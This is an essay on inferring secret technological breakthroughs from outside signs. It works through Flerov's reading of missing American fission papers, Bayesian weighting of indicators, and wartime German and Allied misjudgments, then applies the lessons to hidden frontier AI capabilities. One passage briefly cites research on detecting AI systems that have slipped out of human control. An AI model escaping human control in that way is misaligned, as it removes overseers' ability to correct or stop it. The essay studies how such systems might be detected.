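# Outside indicators of secret technological breakthroughs, from fission research to frontier AI

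## What an outside indicator is and how much it can prove

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

Flerov worked from something that any reader of the journals could have noticed, without an informant in an American laboratory. Governments may now have to reason about artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, because an AI developer, whether a company or a state laboratory, can build a system much more capable than anything it sells and keep it on its own computers. The question is what a government can learn about a developer that tells it nothing.

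The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discussed part of this problem at a workshop in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration of AI research was, but broadly agreed that it was possible. It could happen secretly inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. The problem also has a military side. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a world in which rival states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They argue that this balance stays stable only if each side can see much of what the other is doing.

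How much a government must rely on outside indicators depends on where the developer is. A government that knows little about a domestic company has usually not used all its powers to find out more. Toner and colleagues note that US officials can make informal requests, invite testimony or use existing law to require private disclosure, though strict legal duties may make companies more guarded in what they share informally. None of these methods works on a foreign laboratory, so Toner and colleagues suggest that governments consider intelligence collection there. A suspicious sign at a domestic company therefore mainly helps officials decide what to ask, while the same sign abroad may be the only evidence they have.

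### Terms

An outside indicator is a sign of a secret programme that people can observe without help from insiders. Flerov's indicator was publication silence, a fall in published work on a subject where outsiders expected it to continue. Hiring, purchases of materials, share prices, official advice and unusual security can also be indicators.

Spies, leakers, defectors and whistleblowers are inside sources, not outside indicators, though a government often needs an inside source to confirm what an indicator suggests. An informant may lie or be mistaken, while an outside indicator is more often accurate but ambiguous. For example, papers on a subject may really have stopped appearing, but it is hard to know why. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick made a similar distinction in *A Theorem for Prediction*. He wrote that analysts could ignore the question of reliability for much of the evidence from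 technical collection, but that it might "loom large" for reports from people.

Developer cooperation means that a developer gives a government reports or test access, or allows inspections, by choice or because the law requires it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run them, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A capability gain is an increase in what an AI system can do, whether or not its developer releases the system.

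Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that the public cannot use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google reserved for its own engineers, and notes that the major commercial models all spend months inside the company before release. Some hidden capability is therefore normal, and a leading company probably has something better than it sells, even if outsiders have seen no signs of it. It is harder to tell whether the company has made a breakthrough, meaning a gain well beyond what outsiders expect.

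### Weighing a single sign

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability from the eighteenth century, gives the arithmetic for changing an opinion in the light of evidence. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before seeing the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common something is in general. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a secret breakthrough exists than if it does not. Zlotnick explained it with poker chips. One box holds 60 red chips for every 40 blue, and another holds 40 red for every 60 blue. A gambler draws a chip from an unmarked box, and it is red. The probability of drawing red is 0.6 from the mostly red box and 0.4 from the mostly blue one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 to 2, so even odds become 3 to 2 in favour of the mostly red box.

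The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose that 2% of laboratories in a field have a secret breakthrough, which makes the odds 1 to 49. Suppose also that 90% of those laboratories stop publishing, and that 30% of the rest stop for other reasons. The likelihood ratio of silence is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so a laboratory's silence raises the odds that it has a secret breakthrough to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%.

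Many people find this figure low because silence follows nine in ten breakthroughs, but counting laboratories makes it easier to understand. Out of 1,000 laboratories, 20 have a breakthrough, and 18 of those fall silent. Of the remaining 980, 294 also fall silent. An analyst who raised the alarm over every silent laboratory would be right 18 times and wrong 294 times. The 294 errors are false positives, in which the analyst infers a breakthrough that does not exist. The two laboratories that had a breakthrough and kept publishing are false negatives, because the analyst misses their breakthroughs.

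The result in this example depends mostly on the 30%, the share of laboratories without a breakthrough that are silent anyway. AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their methods from competitors. If that share is 85%, the ratio falls to 90 divided by 85, barely above 1, and silence raises the probability of a breakthrough only from 2% to about 2.1%.

CIA analysts faced this problem in the 1970s, when they applied Bayes' rule to the risk of war in the Middle East. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives the example of an Israeli finance minister who described the country's economic situation as one of war and scarcity. An imagined analyst thinks this remark 99% likely if Israel is planning to attack Syria and 80% likely if it is not. The remark therefore raises a 10% probability of a planned attack to only about 12%. Schweitzer also warned against reading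 more precision into such figures than they deserve, and this warning applies even more to a government guessing at the habits of AI laboratories.

Evidence that looks damning in hindsight may have proved little at the time, because another explanation fitted it almost as well. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a great power that moves troops towards a small neighbour's border before invading. Threats and military alerts have already convinced the analyst that the great power means at least to frighten its neighbour. Troop movements fit intimidation almost as well as invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds of invasion hardly change. Similarly, an analyst who already knows that a laboratory guards its trade secrets learns little from one more sign of secrecy. Silence on one subject from a laboratory that still publishes freely on others would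 be better evidence, because a general policy of commercial secrecy does not explain it as well.

### Adding signs together

A second sign can raise the probability considerably. Suppose the silent laboratory in the first example, where 30% of the others are also silent, makes an unexplained purchase of specialised equipment, and that such purchases are five times as common among laboratories with a secret breakthrough as among those without one. The odds of a breakthrough rise from 3:49 to 15:49, and the probability from about 6% to about 23%. People who don't do the arithmetic tend to adjust their estimates too little. In experiments at the University of Michigan that Zlotnick describes, students read invented scenarios of a developing crisis and judged each event in turn. When their judgments of the individual events implied odds of 19:1 in favour of war, they typically estimated the odds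 at 2:1.

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent both among laboratories with a breakthrough and among those without one. Within each group, seeing one sign must not change the chance of seeing the other. Signs that share some other cause fail this test. Suppose that, instead of buying equipment, the silent laboratory withdraws its staff from conferences. Among silent laboratories, 95% of those with a breakthrough do this and 90% of those without. Among laboratories that still publish, only 5% do it in either case. Taken alone, the withdrawal has a ratio of about 2.8. An analyst who multiplies that by the 3 for silence gets a probability of about 15%. But both signs come from one decision to keep the staff quiet. Once the analyst knows about the silence, the withdrawal has a ratio of only 95 to 90, so the right answer is still about 6%.

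Zlotnick's working rule was to combine items so closely related that judging them separately would be double counting. Several photographs of the same missile site under construction counted as one unit of evidence, as did repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme. The rule's drawback is that it leaves few units, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting odds.

A CIA exercise in 1967 shows how heavily the conclusion depends on the starting odds. Analysts reassessed the 1962 evidence on whether the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba. Before 1962, more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged missiles on the island, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. The analysts started with odds of 10 to 1 against. The evidence brought the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October, shortly before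 photographs confirmed the missiles. A very large collection effort had moved the odds by a factor of ten. Had the analysts started at 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left them at 10 to 1 against when the missiles were already on their way. The analysts also knew the outcome when they chose their ratios, so there is reason for some caution about how well the method worked.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the complete failure of warning before the Japanese attack on the United States fleet in 1941. She distinguished signals, which point towards the coming event, from noise, the mass of information that points elsewhere. According to the publisher's summary of her book, *Pearl Harbor*, several agencies held parts of the evidence, but some parts were lost among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and bureaucracy or security rules held up others. Nobody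 can multiply the likelihood ratios for evidence that is scattered across offices. The book's foreword describes a "poverty of expectations" as the greater danger. In terms of probability, this means starting with odds so low that no realistic amount of evidence could matter.

Signs of AI activity are similarly scattered. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have slipped out of human control, a different problem that involves some of the same traces. Network traffic, billing records and procurement documents belong to separate intelligence disciplines, and Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines them to detect such systems.

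A low probability can still justify action. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes an analyst who must choose between raising an alert and waiting to learn more. In the simplest version of that choice, acting makes sense when the probability of a breakthrough times the harm of missing it exceeds the probability that there is none times the harm of a false alarm. If the probability of a breakthrough is 6%, missing it would have to be about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 23%, it would have to be a little over three times as harmful. Spending a few weeks of an analyst's time would easily be justified at either probability, but accusing a rival state or starting a rushed programme to catch up with one might not be justified even at 23%.

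### Existence, kind and stage

An indicator of a secret breakthrough may show that a programme exists, what kind of programme it is, or how far it has got. Strong evidence of one can be worthless as evidence of another. Missing papers on fission suggest that a programme exists and that it concerns fission, but they reveal very little about whether its physicists are one year from a bomb or ten.

Existence is usually the easiest thing to establish, but it is hard to establish for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges covert AI research harder to detect than past programmes for weapons of mass destruction, since chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a secret site with the power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and finds that hiding one would be difficult but that observers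 could not rule it out with full confidence. Researchers may be harder to hide than data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them in secret.

The size of a site often doesn't show what kind of programme it houses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some methods of finding hidden sites may not, by themselves, distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. Even a confirmed data centre could be training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Hiring can narrow down the possibilities. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company that lays off junior research engineers and recruits research scientists may expect AI to take over the engineering soon.

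Stage is the hardest to establish. Compute limits what a developer could have trained but does not show what the training achieved. The most direct measures of progress, such as the size of the tasks that researchers hand to AI systems or the gap between internal and released models, are available only inside the company. Hiring patterns may lag, because AI systems could sideline human staff before hiring numbers change. Evidence on stage also goes out of date. Zlotnick observed that evidence about a government's current policy loses value as the weeks pass. In a fast-moving field, a sound estimate of a laboratory's progress in January may be badly wrong by summer. A government is likely to need an inside source or the developer's cooperation, especially to determine stage.

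### Four questions for each case

Any case of this kind, in physics or in AI, raises the same four questions.

- What was visible? Only what outsiders could observe at the time counts, and what archives or memoirs revealed later does not.
- What did the observer infer? "They have a project" is a smaller claim than "they are ahead of us", and needs less evidence.
- Was the inference right? One correct guess does not make a reliable method. Historians also hear more about the silences that hid something than about those that hid nothing, so famous cases make indicators look better than they are.
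- Did anyone act? Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

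## Flerov and the missing fission papers, 1940–1943

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it, a process they named fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. For some months, laboratories in several countries published their findings almost immediately. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were voluntarily withholding their most important results.

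### How the papers disappeared

Outsiders could see very little of how this happened. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) from the physicists' private papers and later interviews. The main figure was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear researchers in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, as it was with the mechanisms he then had in mind. After the discovery of fission he raised the idea again, this time with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who replied "Nuts!"

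In late January 1939, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans Halban, a colleague of the French physicist Frédéric Joliot. It said that Joliot's experiments were secret, and Szilard concluded that Joliot was working on fission. He was right, but the telegram may have been about something else. Joliot's group took up fission only in late January, after the addressee had left Paris, and Weart could not establish what the message was about.

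Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February, suggesting that they might have to withhold results and promising a cable if he and his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just sent their own papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to stop publication. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

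On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a detailed plan. Laboratories would keep sending papers to the journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would print nothing until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Szilard's circle enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*. Only the French had not yet agreed.

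Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and as far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group supported the plan. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, and they feared that others would publish first. They believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to answer the same question, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. An American news report had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the main result. Szilard explained that the Washington work concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish at once.

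The Columbia papers then went to press, and on 22 April *Nature* published a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The French paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments before any secret project existed, and it may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union, where Flerov worked.

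The war brought about the secrecy that Szilard had been unable to achieve. From September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld work on fission and on any other subject even remotely connected with the military. In the United States and the Soviet Union, both still neutral, publication continued almost as before. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work. He also persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis and Louis Turner, at Princeton, to delay a paper. Turner had worked out that a reactor should turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium.

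On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step towards making plutonium, though they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, by then chaired a small committee on uranium publications at the National Research Council and was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and publish them later with their original dates. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now agreed to it. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, though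 it let through some papers it considered harmless.

The American government took no part in this. Its uranium committee was almost inactive, and when Szilard asked it in April to act on secrecy, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. The papers therefore stopped before the United States had a serious bomb programme. A reader who concluded in July 1940 that the Americans were building a bomb would have been wrong, though the same conclusion was right by 1942.

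### What Flerov saw and wrote

Georgy Flerov worked in Igor Kurchatov's group at the Leningrad Physical-Technical Institute, one of the main Soviet centres for nuclear physics. In 1940 Kurchatov asked him and Konstantin Petrzhak to observe neutrons from uranium with an ionisation chamber, a detector that registers the fragments of split nuclei. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they were surprised to find that the chamber kept registering fission after they removed the neutron source. They had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it.

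Flerov and Petrzhak reported the spontaneous fission of uranium in the *Physical Review* in 1940. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site, cites Igor Golovin, a biographer of Kurchatov, on the lack of any American response. Flerov therefore had a specific reason to expect papers that never came. The report came out the same summer Breit started collecting American fission papers, so physicists who wanted to publish a follow-up in America would have had to get it past his committee. But scientists overlook good work for many reasons besides secrecy. Gregor Mendel's paper on heredity, another of the bookseller's examples, went unnoticed for more than thirty years.

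The German invasion of June 1941 halted Soviet nuclear research, and Flerov went into the army, which sent him on an air force engineering course. In December he got permission to travel to Kazan, where his institute had moved, and gave a talk on the military use of nuclear energy. Isai Gurevich, a physicist who attended, remembered the talk as "very serious and well-grounded". But *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes the reaction of the audience, especially the institute's director, Abram Ioffe, as very restrained.

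According to The New York Review of Books, which draws on the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Flerov seems to have noticed the missing papers after failing to persuade his colleagues and government officials, and the discovery made him more determined. He already believed that a bomb was possible and that his country should be working on one, so he needed much less persuading than a neutral reader would have.

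We don't know exactly which journals Flerov looked at. Holloway refers to American journals. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, names *Physical Review Letters*, but that journal began only in 1958. Flerov much more likely looked at the *Physical Review*, which printed nearly all the important American physics papers and had printed his own. The library also says that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years, but this is probably too strong, since Breit's committee did let some papers through.

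In several letters in 1942, Flerov based his case on more than the missing papers. He sent Kurchatov pages of calculations for a chain reaction with fast neutrons and a sketch of a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another. According to the museum, Flerov wrote to Stalin when Kurchatov didn't answer. He proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work. He also wrote to Stalin's secretary and to Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for applying science to the war effort. In the letter to Kaftanov, quoted by the historian German Goncharov, Flerov argued that the first state with a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world.

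These passages concern the danger of falling behind. The observation about the journals appears in a note in *Атомная эра* on the letters to Kaftanov, Stalin and Stalin's secretary. According to the note, Flerov took the sudden end of foreign publications as a sign of secret work on nuclear weapons in the West, but it doesn't attribute the remark to a particular letter. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project"), add that the fate of the original letters to the government is still unclear, although the substance of Flerov's proposals is well known. It is therefore hard to say how much weight he gave the missing papers when writing to each man.

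Vitaly Khlopin, who headed the Radium Institute and the Academy of Sciences' Uranium Commission, drew the same conclusion at about the same time. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the academy whether anyone could make practical use of nuclear energy. Khlopin replied that foreign publications on it had almost stopped over the past year. He thought this was the only reason to believe that foreign governments considered the work important and were doing it in secret. The question itself may have given him another hint, since military intelligence was unlikely to ask it for no reason.

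Khlopin nevertheless gave the opposite advice. In the same reply he judged it very unlikely that anyone would use nuclear energy for military purposes during the war. He had been sceptical before. In 1940 two physicists in Kharkov had proposed a uranium bomb, and his institute reviewed their proposal in April 1941. Their design was unworkable, but the basic idea was sound. The Wilson Center's *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, a translation of that review, calls the practical use of energy from fission "a more or less distant prospect". Flerov and Khlopin agreed about what the missing papers meant but disagreed about whether anyone could build a bomb in time, which they could not determine from the journals.

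### The case for an ordinary explanation

Physicists who leave their laboratories to work on radar stop publishing, whether or not anyone is building a nuclear bomb. Flerov knew this from his own country, where nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing war work. Kurchatov, for example, was protecting warships against magnetic mines. An American who looked for Soviet fission papers in early 1942 and applied Flerov's reasoning would have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not exist.

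A delayed Soviet paper shows how easily this mistake could happen. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton wrote a two-part review of fission for a Soviet physics journal. The first part came out in 1941. They submitted the second part that year too, with a correct estimate of critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. According to Dyakov and Gurevich, the journal did not publish the second part until 1983. Later secrecy may explain most of the delay, but a Soviet bomb programme cannot explain why the article did not appear in 1941.

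The timing of the American silence supports Flerov's inference. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, about eighteen months after Breit began his censorship. Some American physicists took up military research before then, so war work remains a possible explanation for an early stop, but a weaker one. But accounts differ on when the papers stopped. Dyakov and Gurevich put the disappearance of open publications on uranium in mid-1940, whereas Khlopin wrote in 1942 of a near stop over the past year. A decline in 1941 and 1942 would be roughly what to expect if physicists were simply moving to war work.

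A gap in publications on one subject is better evidence of secrecy than a general decline. Breit's rules covered only papers related to fission, so the gap in American journals should have been fairly narrow in 1940 and 1941. In Britain and Germany, scientists withheld anything remotely military, so the gap was wider and was weaker evidence of work on a bomb. Accounts of Flerov's discovery differ on how wide a gap he noticed. The version from Holloway's book refers to nuclear physics, while the Linda Hall Library refers only to fission.

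Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov*, a popular biography, adds that the authors had disappeared along with the subject. This detail fits both explanations, since physicists stop publishing whether they are designing radar sets or a bomb, though many readers find it especially convincing. Flerov would have had stronger evidence if the well-known fission specialists had kept publishing on other subjects.

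By 1942 the gap in American journals had both causes, so it was weaker evidence than popular accounts make it seem. Flerov's conclusion was reasonable and correct, but it was not certain.

### What the missing papers left open

The absence of fission papers from journals looked much the same in the summer of 1940, when a handful of physicists were reviewing manuscripts by post, as it did in 1942, when the United States had a secret project. A foreign government most needed to know about the change from postal review to a secret project, but could not detect it from the journals.

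The missing papers also left outsiders unable to tell which ideas had worked. By the time Breit's system began, Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they cause more fissions. Columbia kept the result unpublished at the request of George Pegram, the group's administrative head, although Fermi thought secrecy absurd. Weart notes that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had concluded that a bomb could be made by separating enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Turner had pointed the way to plutonium.

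Flerov based his sketch of a bomb on his own physics, and he could have drawn it even if the Americans had kept publishing. Soviet scientists learned about some of the hidden results from spies. Kurchatov, by then in charge of the Soviet project, realised only in March 1943, after reading intelligence reports, that he should add plutonium to the programme.

An outsider also could not easily tell one country's secrecy from another's. According to the Linda Hall Library, Flerov argued that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb. Both had begun research, but they were at very different stages. Flerov saw some of the evidence for this in 1945, when he went to Germany with a Soviet mission that found the German project had not got very far.

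### What persuaded the Soviet government

Soviet spies had obtained much better information before Flerov gave his talk in Kazan. Dyakov and Gurevich write that by October 1941 the foreign intelligence service had the text of one of the two reports of the MAUD Committee, a British group that studied the military use of nuclear energy. This internal report analysed whether a bomb was possible, a question the missing papers left open, and recommended how to proceed. Flerov evidently knew nothing about it.

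In *Атомная эра* and in Dyakov and Gurevich's history, the main events run in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | Soviet foreign intelligence has the text of a MAUD report |
| December 1941 | Flerov speaks in Kazan |
| Spring and summer 1942 | Flerov writes to Kaftanov, Stalin and Stalin's secretary |
| May 1942 | Military intelligence asks the Academy of Sciences about nuclear energy |
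| 5 June 1942 | A government commission recalls Flerov and other physicists from the army |
| August 1942 | Military intelligence sends its material to Kaftanov |
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin signs the decree that restarts uranium research |

Popular Russian accounts treat either Flerov's letter to Stalin or his letter to Kaftanov as decisive. There is little evidence that the letter to Stalin was, because nobody has established that Stalin read it. Stalin signed the September decree as head of the State Defence Committee, the small body that ran the Soviet war effort, but other people had prepared it.

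The case for the letter to Kaftanov is stronger. In a memoir published in 1985, Kaftanov recalled that Flerov's letter and material from military intelligence had both led him to approach Ioffe. They then sent the State Defence Committee a short letter calling for a research centre on atomic weapons, which became the basis of the decree, according to *Атомная эра*. Kaftanov was also unusually well prepared to understand Flerov, because before the German invasion he had visited the Berlin laboratory of Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission.

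In 1942 Kaftanov also received a notebook containing notes on uranium, which Soviet forces had taken from a German officer. It was useful evidence of German interest, but it could not confirm what Flerov had inferred about the Americans. By September Kaftanov had a scientist's letter, the captured notebook and a set of intelligence reports, all suggesting that he should act. His memoir, written four decades later, cannot show which of them he would have acted on alone.

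Holloway is cautious, and the review of his book concludes that it is unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to the spies. They write that secret reports on British and American work after June 1941 overturned the earlier assumption that a bomb was impossible in the foreseeable future.

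Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) described a "bitter dispute" in Russia over how much scientists and intelligence officers had each contributed to the Soviet bomb. The underlying question was whether Russia could make real advances of its own or had to borrow and steal from the West. Russian institutions have had their own reasons to take sides. The foreign intelligence service released a collection of wartime documents in 1992, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) suggests that the service wanted to repair a reputation badly damaged by the failed coup of August 1991. *Атомная эра* is subtitled "the contribution of the Academy of Sciences" and counts Flerov and Ioffe as part of that contribution. The documents may be sound, but each institution chose which ones to emphasise.

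The order of events suggests that the intelligence reports did more than Flerov's letter to Stalin to bring about the decree. Flerov's arguments had not persuaded Ioffe in December, and Khlopin was still sceptical in the spring. The decree came several months after the letter, but within about two months of military intelligence sending its material to Kaftanov. Military intelligence was also asking questions about nuclear energy by May, so its reports would probably have reached Kaftanov even if Flerov had written to nobody. Without those reports, Flerov would have had to persuade the government against the advice of its senior specialist on uranium.

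His letters may have had more influence on who ran the project. *Атомная эра* argues that the roles of Flerov and Ioffe helped determine the choice of Kurchatov, their colleague from the Leningrad institute, as scientific leader. Khlopin was the obvious alternative because he headed the Uranium Commission. In January 1943 he sent officials a long work plan, which opened with some annoyance that nobody had consulted him about the decree. Flerov also benefited. Ioffe pressed for his full release from the army, and Flerov rejoined the institute's staff on 20 August 1942, more than a month before the decree.

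The government's first response was small. The decree told the Academy of Sciences to resume research, set up a special nuclear laboratory and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Kurchatov read the intelligence material in the autumn and reported in November that the Soviet Union had fallen behind Britain and the United States, but he left open whether a bomb could work. Serious work began only in the spring of 1943, and an order that August listed eleven scientists as the new laboratory's staff. Work accelerated greatly after August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the American project public.

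## What Germany and the Allies concluded about each other's uranium work

The British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations when news of the Hiroshima bombing arrived on 6 August 1945. Nine of the ten had worked on uranium during the war, and several did not believe the news. Germany had missed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which cost about two billion dollars and employed about 120,000 people at its peak. The Americans had made the opposite mistake, believing for most of the war that they were racing a large German bomb programme when Germany had only a small research project.

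### Why the Germans missed it

Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, could have drawn the same conclusion as Flerov. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, reports that Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published no work on uranium fission since January 1940. Hahn thought there had been a Russian paper on spontaneous fission, and probably meant Flerov's. The gap was real but began later than he said, since the *Physical Review* printed Flerov's report in the summer of 1940. Wellerstein credits Hahn only with noticing the gap in retrospect.

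The scientists remembered other signs of American interest. Hahn had received scientific papers from two American collaborators until 1940. That year Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist on the German project, heard from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, with General Electric. Weizsäcker didn't think much of the man's ability, but he reasoned that if someone was employing him for this, the Americans must be working on the problem. The inference was sensible, but the hiring showed only that some work existed in 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project.

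Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When the others said it hadn't, he suggested that some American amateur was bluffing. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a BBC broadcast at nine that evening ended the doubt that the bomb was real. Heisenberg and his colleagues still found it hard to believe that the Americans had separated uranium isotopes on a large scale or made plutonium in a reactor, the two ways to get material for a bomb.

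Heisenberg's idea of how much material a bomb needed was part of the difficulty. He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, and Hahn reminded him that he had once said a bomb would need very little. Anyone who thinks a bomb takes tons of uranium-235 will think a rival is very unlikely to have built one. Walker argues, however, that much of the confusion at Farm Hall came from a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone, more than from poor physics.

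The recordings no longer exist. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British transcribed only the parts they considered important and reused the discs, and that most of the text survives only in English translation. Historians still disagree about whether the scientists had wanted to build a bomb. Their surprise is easier to accept, but not everyone expressed it. Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing that evening.

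The Germans' opinion of their own work also misled them. On 4 June 1942, Heisenberg and several colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Heisenberg told him that the scientific problem was solved but that production would take years. German History in Documents and Images gives the estimate as at least three to five years. Speer was willing to spend millions of marks, but the scientists asked for only several hundred thousand. In July 1943, Rudolf Mentzel of the Reich Research Council, which oversaw the work, reported that the research would not soon produce usable engines or explosives, and that the enemy therefore could have no surprise in store.

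Mentzel assumed that if German physicists could not do it, nobody else could. Many of the scientists seem to have agreed, and Wellerstein notes that even near the end of the war they expected the Allies to be desperate for German reactor research. This is a clear example of what the foreword to Wohlstetter's book called a poverty of expectations. German physicists had also been withholding fission papers since September 1939, while working on a modest project. If they noticed the American silence, they may have assumed it hid an equally modest one.

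Scraps of intelligence did reach the scientists. Walther Gerlach, who took charge of German uranium research around the end of 1943, said two days before Hiroshima that all the information he had received about enemy work was absurd. A contact in Switzerland once told Heisenberg that the Americans had built a new plant for heavy water, a form of water made with a heavier isotope of hydrogen. The report was correct, as the Manhattan Project had upgraded a plant in British Columbia and built three more in the United States. Heisenberg didn't find it very exciting, perhaps because German reactor experiments also used heavy water as a moderator, so the Americans seemed to be doing much the same thing.

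Heisenberg also recalled an official asking him in the summer of 1944 about a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. He told the story several times at Farm Hall, and in one version he had answered that such a bomb was impossible, while in another he had said it was entirely possible. If the first version is right, the government checked the rumour with the man whose estimate had led it to expect no bomb.

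### German questions and Groves's answer

German intelligence asked about American atomic research, but at least one of the agents it asked was working for the FBI. Batvinis (2014), a former FBI agent, describes how the Abwehr, German military intelligence, sent the Argentine businessman Jorge Mosquera to spy in America. Mosquera offered his services to the Americans instead. In November 1941 he told the FBI that his handler wanted to know about experiments on the "shattering of atoms". The microdots he carried, documents photographed down to the size of a full stop, confirmed the request.

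The FBI set up a radio station in Mosquera's name in an isolated house on Long Island and contacted Germany in February 1942. A few weeks later, its operators mentioned that atomic information was hard to collect. The Germans replied the next day that the subject was very important, which was the fastest reply they ever sent. According to Newsday's *House of secrets* (2022), the FBI agents knew nothing about fission, so they sent material from magazine articles in which American scientists speculated about it. This apparently satisfied the Germans.

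Batvinis believes that these German questions helped persuade Roosevelt in 1942 to develop the bomb, but this is hard to establish. Roosevelt had already authorised a new committee on the subject in December 1941, and Newsday says that nobody knows how much influence the questions had. *ND-98* (2004), the FBI's short account of the case, leaves out the atomic questions.

In February 1945, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told the White House that a German agent under FBI control had received new questions. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans were producing heavy water, which laboratories were using large quantities of uranium, how those laboratories protected their workers, and what covering they put on uranium rods, tubes and plates. Wellerstein points out that a reactor designer would ask such questions. The list did not mention uranium enrichment, which increases the share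 of uranium-235, and its writer evidently didn't know that huge American reactors were already running with carbon as the moderator.

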